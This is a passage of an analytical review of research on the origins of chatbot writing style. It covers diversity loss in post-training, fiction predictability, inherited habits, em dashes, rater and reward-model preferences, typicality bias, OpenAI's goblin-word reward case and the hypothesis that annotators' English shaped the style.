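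The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Karouzos and colleagues compared three lines of Olmo 3 that start from the same base model. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line goes straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

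| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came at supervised fine-tuning, while a substantial part of Instruct's came at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the training examples. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Fine-tuning on examples from two models with similar habits leaves little variety for DPO to remove.

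This explanation is plausible, but the two lines differ in more than their sources. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, so it began with low diversity and recovered some. Retraining itself might explain part of that recovery. The researchers did rule out reasoning before answering as the cause of the Think models' low diversity, because diversity didn't return when they made the models answer directly.

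Training mainly reduced variety of meaning. In short stories, the Think line's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A model can vary its words and still tell much the same story each time, so lost diversity should not be equated with the house style.

Not all of the lost variety is worth keeping. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from fewer errors. In creative writing, an automatic judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, which was not rewarded for creative writing, wrote stories about as varied as the base model's, but the judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time.

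### Predictability in fiction

Professional fiction is a harder test, because good authors often avoid the obvious next sentence. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, had 28 models continue stories from *The New Yorker* and from a collection written in workshops by skilled writers. The models wrote one sentence at a time, always following the author's own text up to that point. Sui then compared each model's sentence with the author's by how surprising the model found them:

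surprisal = −average of log P(token | everything before it)

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0. The table gives the ratio of the author's surprisal to the model's for some of the *New Yorker* results. A ratio of 2 means that the author's sentences had twice the surprisal of the model's.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
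|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

The base models already show a roughly twofold gap, so post-training didn't create it. Post-training widened the gap in most families but hardly changed it in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small, so the widening isn't inevitable. Within the OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families, the gap widened less in larger models.

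These ratios overstate the difference, because each model scored its own sentences as well as the author's, and a model's own choices are predictable to it. When Sui had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score text from four other post-trained models, the ratios dropped to between 1.02 and 1.16. For the *New Yorker* stories, the author's sentences had a median perplexity of 22.5, meaning that predicting each token was about as hard as choosing among 22.5 equally likely ones. The models' sentences scored between 15.4 and 21.3. The authors' sentences were still less predictable, but by much less than a factor of two.

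This check included no base models. The widening in the table therefore shows that post-training makes a model assign a higher probability to its own next word, but it is weaker evidence that a reader would find the prose more predictable.

Sui relies more on a measure of how much a sentence depends on the story before it:

dependence = average of [log P(token | story and sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far)]

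A high value means that the story makes the sentence much easier to predict, as when a scene ends the way everything before it suggested. Every model's sentences depended on the story more than the authors' did. The effect of post-training is less clear. On the *New Yorker* stories, the gap between models and authors widened in seven of the eleven pairs of base and post-trained models, mostly by a small amount, narrowed in three and stayed the same in one. The measure therefore distinguishes models from professional authors better than it distinguishes base models from assistants.

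In a set of post-trained models, Sui also found a larger gap in dependence for creative writing (2.15) than for news (1.73) or essays (1.71). This agrees with Milička and colleagues' finding that an assistant's register is most out of place in stories. But predictability is at most a small part of what makes prose good or bad, since its correlation with quality scores from a model trained on experts' preferences averaged only about 0.1 in either direction.

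### Habits passed from model to model

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns the incidental habits of whoever wrote its examples, and for many current models an older model wrote them. A new assistant can therefore pick up an older one's phrasing and layout even if nobody chose them, and pass them on when its own answers become training data.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had gained little or no ability on tasks that the examples didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's style without its accuracy, and raters had trouble telling the difference.

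Developers now use model-written examples on a much larger scale. Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million for Olmo 3's Think line alone. The Instruct line started from the Think model and was then also trained on answers from OpenAI models, so it may have habits from several companies' models. Some of those models were probably trained on other models' text too.

Preference learning can also introduce the style. In Olmo 3's training pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. Training on these pairs favours the large model's habits, whether or not readers like them.

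Developers can filter out a fixed phrase such as "As an AI language model...", but a preference for "-ing" clauses is much harder to remove, because each clause looks like acceptable English.

Several findings fit this account. Qiu and colleagues found that differences in layout, openings and closings became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, when a model would first copy them from its examples. Anand and colleagues found that the internal component they linked to the style was similar in most of the larger models, even across developers. Shared sources of training text would explain that similarity, but so would raters with similar tastes. Sui suggests that the especially large gaps in Google's Gemma 3 models may come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match a larger one's outputs, but didn't test this.

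Inheritance is well established as a mechanism, but how much of the house style it explains is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning separate copies of one base model on the same prompts, using a different model's answers for each copy, and comparing the resulting habits. The Olmo 3 lines come close to this, but they differ in their prompts and starting points as well as in the source of their answers.

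Inheritance also makes base models a less reliable baseline. Web pages written since late 2022 include chatbot text, and base training may end with assistant-like material, as Olmo 3's does. A recent base model may therefore already have some of the style. If so, comparing it with its assistant version will understate how much post-training of one kind or another has contributed.

### A claim that post-training makes no difference

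Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that the style arises as a model writes, not from post-training. On this view, users mostly ask for explanations, which leads the model to draw on the formal, expository writing it has learned. Some features then reinforce themselves, because a model that has written one numbered item is likely to write another.

To test this, Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models. Each feature's rate was divided by its rate in a large collection of human text:

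amplification = rate in the model's text / rate in human text

The table shows the average amplification for the four models that came in both a base and a post-trained version. A value of 1 means the model uses a feature as often as people do.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% |
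| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% |

Three of the four rose, each more than doubling. None of the changes was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.26 or more, and Mahapatra concludes from this that post-training doesn't worsen the style. But the lack of significance means only that the test couldn't rule out chance, and with features that vary so widely, it could easily miss a real effect.

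The averages are also too unreliable to support a conclusion in the other direction. The post-trained OLMo model used headers at almost 2,100 times the human rate, and this one feature makes up more than four-fifths of its average. The rate is so high largely because of the human text used for comparison. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with Dolma, a collection in which headers are extremely rare, and the other models with the Pile, in which headers are about 800 times as common. Measured against the Pile, the same OLMo model would have used headers at about 2.6 times the human rate.

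Mahapatra is right that the kind of request matters. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy, and an essay on remote work will contain more formal connectives than a random sample of the web. Comparisons should therefore use texts of the same genre. Anand and colleagues compared such texts and found a large difference between base and post-trained models.

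Mahapatra also proposes a remedy, which is to change how the base model learns. Ordinary training minimises the model's prediction error. The proposed version also rewards entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens:

loss = prediction error − λ × entropy

The number λ sets the strength of the reward. Mahapatra trained four small models of 410 million parameters from scratch, each with a different λ.

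| λ | Average amplification | Perplexity | Share of distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra favours the strongest setting and reports that it comes 97–98% closer to human feature rates than three commercial chatbots. Yet its perplexity is 787, against 48 for the ordinary model, so it predicts real text very badly. The high variety of its output doesn't show that the writing is good, because a random string of words would also contain few repeated sequences. An average amplification near 1 can also hide large errors, since a feature at 1.9 times the human rate and another at 0.1 times average out to 1. No readers judged the output. The mildest setting looks more promising, with an average amplification of 0.96 and a perplexity of 54, but the experiment involved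 only small base models and can't show whether the benefit would survive post-training.

### Em dashes and Markdown

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) instead traces one famous habit, the em dash, to the text that base models learn from. Much technical text online uses Markdown, a simple notation in which writers type a hash sign for a heading and a hyphen for a bullet point. Dashes in this text often mark the boundary between one item and the next. Freeburg proposes that base models learn to organise text in this way. If a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullets but can keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training strengthens or weakens the em dash habit.

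Freeburg had twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

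The instruction removed nearly all headings, bullets and bold type from every model, but its effect on em dashes varied greatly. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words in a second test that explicitly banned them. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the range of individual writers.

The evidence for an em dash habit that predates post-training comes from one pair of models, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This was the only family in which Freeburg could compare both stages. The base version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, too few to establish a tendency, and its rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is well below the human average. The post-trained version wrote none in 9,241 words, so post-training did not amplify the model's use of em dashes. It also reduced the model's use of Markdown, from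 28 features to 5.

The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain both a model that uses many em dashes (post-training amplified the habit) and one that uses none (post-training suppressed it). Freeburg acknowledges this problem and suggests testing a model trained on text with very little Markdown. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has instead proposed that models learned the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books. Another possible explanation is that raters associate em dashes with educated prose.

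Freeburg's measurements are more useful than the theory because they suggest that developers can raise or lower a model's em dash rate, wherever the habit comes from. Models from different companies probably learned from much of the same web text, but their rates range from zero to more than 10 per 1,000 words. The rate in OpenAI's models fell by almost 90% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

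## What do raters and automatic judges reward?

Preference learning strengthens whatever scores well, so part of chatbots' style may come from what raters, and the programs that stand in for them, reward. Raters tend to choose answers that are longer, use lists and sound familiar. They may also slightly favour some of the words that chatbots overuse, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Reward models and automatic judges also favour several of these features, some more strongly than raters do.

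### Do raters like the words that chatbots overuse?

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated why language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They first compared two versions of one model, then asked people to choose between texts.

For the comparison, they took 9,853 abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They cut each abstract in half and had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, continue the first half. They then used GPT-4o to remove stray comments from the results. The table shows how often some words appeared per million words.

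| Word | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but it started at 0.6 uses per million words, which is only one or two uses in the 2.3 million words of base-model text. "Radar" is in the table because several of the sampled abstracts happened to be about radar, and only the assistant carried the word over into its continuations. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more than the human authors had in their own second halves.

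This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference learning, because the assistant had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, safety training and tool-use training. Juzek and Ward consider preference learning the most plausible cause, arguing that nobody has linked the other steps to overused words. That argument is weak, because supervised fine-tuning seems to change the style of several open models more than any later stage does. A cleaner test would compare versions of a model from before and after preference learning alone, as other researchers have done with Olmo 3.

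The second part tested raters' tastes directly, after a smaller experiment in 2024 had proved inconclusive. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and the Llama assistant wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. Juzek and Ward scored every new abstract by adding up a value for each of its words:

value of a word = percentage increase from base model to assistant / 1,000

"Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, adds 1.16 to an abstract's score, while "of", which rose by 2%, adds 0.002. The researchers kept only abstracts of 90 to 110 words and excluded any that contained one of 21 notorious words, such as "delve" and "realm", because many readers had already learned to dislike them. For each topic, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and used the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The higher-scoring abstracts in these pairs averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones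 1.7, at almost the same length.

The raters were 400 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used, so Juzek and Ward recruited there too, and 90% of their participants were from Africa. Each participant received 20 of the pairs and five check questions. Participants preferred the richer version in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions.

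Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants: 158 who failed attention checks, 18 who repeatedly answered too fast to have read the texts, and 11 who rated too few pairs. Such rates are common in online studies, and ratings from people who didn't read the texts would add noise. But commercial raters may skim too. If skimmers treat certain words as a sign of quality, as Juzek and Ward suggest, a sample of careful readers could understate commercial raters' preference for those words.

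Choosing extreme pairs has the opposite effect. It makes a slight preference easier to detect, but two ordinary drafts would differ less in these words, so raters would presumably split more evenly. The two abstracts in a pair were separate drafts, so they could also differ in sentence structure or emphasis. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern of this kind.

The result is also less certain than it appears. The main test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person supplied up to 20 of them. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, and gave the same average, 0.524. Its p-value was very small, but it came from comparing the average with 0 instead of 0.5, which would be an even split. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the 95% confidence interval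 runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.56. That range includes 0.5, so on this analysis the raters may have had no preference.

"Nuanced" was the word that had risen most in the first part of the study, but when the richer abstract contained it, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison and want more data before drawing conclusions. They suggest that the word stood out to readers, as "delve" does.

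### How a slight preference could become a habit

If the preference is real, training could make it much stronger. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two texts follows from how often raters choose one over the other:

gap = log(0.524 / 0.476) = 0.096

The formula for the best possible result of preference learning, with its penalty β, then gives the effect on the assistant:

new odds = old odds × exp(gap / β)

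Suppose the model was equally likely to write either version before training, so the old odds are 1. With a beta of 0.1, the new odds are exp(0.96), or about 2.6 to 1, so when the model writes one of the two versions, it writes the richer one 72% of the time. That share rises to 87% with a beta of 0.05 and to about 99% with InstructGPT's beta of 0.02.

| Pairs | Raters choosing the richer version | Reward gap | After training, beta 0.1 | After training, beta 0.05 |
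|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4% | 0.096 | 72% | 87% |
| Without "nuanced" | 54.5% | 0.180 | 86% | 97% |
| With "nuanced" | 46.6% | −0.136 | 20% | 6% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' average preference exactly, that the preference is the same for every pair, and that training reaches its ideal end point. It also assumes that the two texts would otherwise earn the same reward. If the plainer version earned an extra 0.2 for being more useful, the net gap would be −0.104, and with a beta of 0.1 the richer version's share would fall to 26%. A slight preference for certain words therefore matters most when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

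The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the theory. Raters with these tastes would have trained the model to avoid "nuanced", yet the Llama assistant used it far more than the base model did. The raters behind Llama's training data may have liked the word before it became a cliché, or the model may have learned it from its fine-tuning examples.

### Length and layout

Well before researchers studied individual words, they noticed that raters prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews this older work, which found that the preferred answers in training data tend to be longer and that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length.

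Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's operators added terms for style:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + style weights × style differences)

The style difference for length is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, then put on the same scale as the other features, so an extra 20 tokens counts for more when the answers are short. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and tone added, using a language model to label the tone.

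| Feature | Weight, August 2024 | Weight, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |

Length matters far more than anything else in the table. A one-unit lead in length raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 56%, while the same lead in lists raises it to less than 51%. However, lists and length often go together. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 analysis, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Adding the style terms also moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th.

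Visitors also preferred answers with a very positive tone, which beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although this figure doesn't adjust for length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask to be insulted. Arena, as the site is now called, gives "Roast me" as an example.

The preference for longer answers extends beyond one website and includes well-educated raters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally offers users a second answer from another model. Nearly 89% of these users had a college degree. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Users also favoured richer formatting. Models that often returned plain text, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, scored higher once the analysis adjusted for formatting.

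These figures don't prove that people like length for its own sake, since a longer answer may contain more useful material. Scale AI's users also seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that they associated the delay with more careful thought, or that its analysis missed some other difference between the answers. A preference for longer answers could have similar explanations.

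Preferences also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that style had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, and the site stopped adjusting its search rankings for style while it studied those effects. In chat, people sometimes choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Arena votes to test reward models on cases in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting.

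### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating style in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise became a numbered list, and "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can introduce other changes, so the model then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one, and the experiment compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

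The researchers tested four reward models and three automatic judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same pairs. Across the five features, people's choices correlated with the exaggerated feature at −0.12 on average, so people mildly disliked it. The average for a strong reward model was +0.36, so it tended to favour the exaggerated feature.

Lists were the exception, because the reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. Most readers therefore seem to like a list when they ask a short factual question, the kind used in this part of the experiment. For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

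To find out why, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut and apply it where it doesn't fit, for example by rewarding jargon that adds nothing.

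The researchers tested this by training the reward models further on pairs of answers in which the rejected one had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preferences and the extra training made them penalise lists more than people do.

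*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two attempts to remove length bias weakened the link between reward and length, but also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their errors on prompts where people want a longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore sets a narrower goal, which allows a reward model to respond to length as long as padding alone never makes it score a wrong answer above a right one.

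### Familiar phrasing

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a more general taste for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have often met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The researchers call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as:

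r(A) = true quality of A + α × log p_base(A)

The number α is the strength of the bias. If training starts from the base model, putting this reward into the formula for preference learning gives:

p_new(A) ∝ p_base(A)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of A / β)

When several answers are equally good, only the first part matters. Suppose two jokes about coffee are equally funny, but a base model is twice as likely to tell the first. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the first joke becomes four times as likely as the second. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and it becomes 32 times as likely. Training thus favours the more typical of two equally good answers, and an assistant may end up telling the same joke every time.

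To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to consider the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of the higher helpfulness rating. The lower figure, 1.42, corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35, more than three times the gap in Juzek and Ward's experiment.

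These values of α can't be used directly in the formula above, because the researchers estimated them from the average log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which for 100 tokens is 100 times as large. "Bias" may also be too strong a word. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a garbled answer is both improbable and unhelpful, so some of the effect may be raters recognising better writing.

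*Verbalized Sampling* reports a second test, which used five base models and 2,500 answer pairs sampled from each of four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The range was 58% to 60% in a dataset where GPT-4 had made the choices, and 52% to 56% in a dataset of summaries that people had judged. The tendency to prefer familiar text is therefore not limited to human raters.

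Typicality could help explain why assistants repeat themselves, but it doesn't explain their odd vocabulary. The Llama base model almost never wrote "nuanced" in its continuations, so a preference only for text that is probable under the base model would have kept the word rare. Typicality also fits poorly with Anand and colleagues' finding that post-trained models reuse fewer of the word sequences found in human text. Not all models lose variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that, depending on the model and dataset, a model's answers can be more varied than the human answers it should match.

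### Automatic judges

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the three judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models were much closer to people on flattery, so replacing a reward model with a judge may change which habits training encourages. Most of the human raters were ordinary paid participants, but other experiments have compared judges with expert writers.

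A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that language models recognise and favour their own answers. This can't explain the results on flattery, because GPT-4o wrote both versions of each answer. It could matter in ordinary training, where a judge often compares answers from different models. If GPT-4.1 favoured prose like its own when it graded answers for Olmo 3, Olmo 3 could have picked up some of GPT-4.1's habits from the grades as well as from the example answers.

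Style can also distract people and automatic judges from content. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that they tended to put style ahead of factual accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), a different paper with a similar title, reports that automatic judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves. A model can therefore win more comparisons after training without becoming more accurate.

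Some of these preferences closely match the stock phrases of chatbots. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks (as in "Sure!"), bold type and length among the features that can raise a reward model's score. An opening like "Great question!" combines an exclamation mark with flattery, so some reward models and judges could score it higher even though it tells the user nothing.

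### The goblins in ChatGPT

Outside researchers rarely see the rewards that shape a commercial chatbot, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of ChatGPT's verbal habits to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. The company checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

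The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy answers mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often, on average, as other answers.

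The instructions explained part of this. To investigate the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with goblins or gremlins higher. This was unintended, as the creatures happened to appear in answers that the reward scored highly for being playful.

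OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which training rewards a tic, the model produces it more often, and some of the model's answers become examples for further training. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had spread too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

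OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

This evidence is more direct than a comparison of base and assistant models, because OpenAI could inspect the reward itself. But this is the company's own summary, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how much higher the goblin answers scored or whether the reward came from human ratings or an automatic judge. It also didn't retrain the model without the reward to see whether the goblins would disappear. The reward was for a deliberately eccentric personality, so the case shows how a tic can arise and spread, but not where more ordinary habits, such as "-ing" clauses, come from.

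## Did the raters' own English shape the style?

Many annotators live in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, which have their own varieties of English, and some features of those varieties may have passed into chatbot prose. The best-known version of this idea traces the word "delve" to Nigeria. It is a reasonable guess, but the few studies that have tested it are small and inconclusive.

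### Where the hypothesis comes from

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had been open to a stranger's pitch until he noticed the word "delve", which he took as a sign of AI. According to an article that ayjay (2025) quotes in the blog post *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, many who replied angrily were from Nigeria, where elevated English is more ordinary and "delve" is not an unusual word.

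In April 2024, Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested a connection between annotators' English and chatbot style in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. According to Willison's (2024) summary, AI companies often hire annotators in countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. If these annotators favour answers that sound like their own formal English, the model learns to write that way.

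Annotators could also pass on their English by writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning. This would explain "delve" only if they often use the word themselves, whereas an explanation based on their preferences requires only that they like it, even slightly, when a model uses it. The article that ayjay quotes gives another explanation, which doesn't involve annotators: models learn from nearly the whole internet, so regional usages from a large English-speaking country can spread.

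Little is known about who trained ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the annotators of its predecessor, InstructGPT, and the 19 who replied included one Zimbabwean but no Nigerians or Kenyans. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that 45% of the annotators surveyed were American and 30% Filipino. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but their job was to label harmful text, which doesn't give a model prose to imitate.

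### The search for 21 overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and early 2024, and found about 7,300. Starting with the largest increases, they set aside words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 whose rise had none.

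Some of these had nothing to do with chatbots. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They kept only the 21 words that it used significantly more often than the human authors had. These are forms of only 14 different words. Four are forms of "delve", for example, and three are forms of "underscore". The table shows uses per million words for some of them.

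| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, early 2024 | GPT-3.5's abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 |
| delve | 0.58 | 8.50 | 19.46 |
| showcasing | 0.59 | 8.79 | 30.19 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 319.37 |

Juzek and Ward then looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of comparable text collections from different countries. The words were not especially common in any variety of English, which counts against Hern's hypothesis. But most of the collections contain only about a million words, and "delve" appears just once or twice per million words in the news texts, Wikipedia pages and older abstracts they also checked. Even if people in one country used it several times as often as people elsewhere, a collection of this size might not show it.

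The overused words also change from model to model. In abstracts by the later GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell to 23 uses per million words while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Juzek and Ward suggest several possible reasons, including deliberate correction by OpenAI, raters who had grown tired of "delve", and differences in their own method. A stable regional preference wouldn't by itself produce this change.

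In their last test, the researchers checked whether people prefer the words. GPT-3.5 wrote two versions of each abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. The researchers couldn't find out who the commercial raters were, so they recruited 201 people in India and analysed 607 choices. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference wasn't significant. In half of the pairs, the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, and people chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version without the words about 48% of the time, which is too close to an even split to show a preference.

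Juzek and Ward call the experiment inconclusive. By 2024 some participants may already have associated "delve" with ChatGPT. Forcing a model to use particular words can also spoil an abstract, for example if it has to include "surpasses" when the word doesn't fit the study's findings. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about Nigerian English, because all the participants were in India. The researchers' larger experiment in 2025 recruited mostly Africans, but it left out "delve" and had no comparison group from elsewhere. To show that raters favour their own variety of English, an experiment would have to give the same pairs to people from several countries.

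### Llama before and after a platform closed in Nigeria

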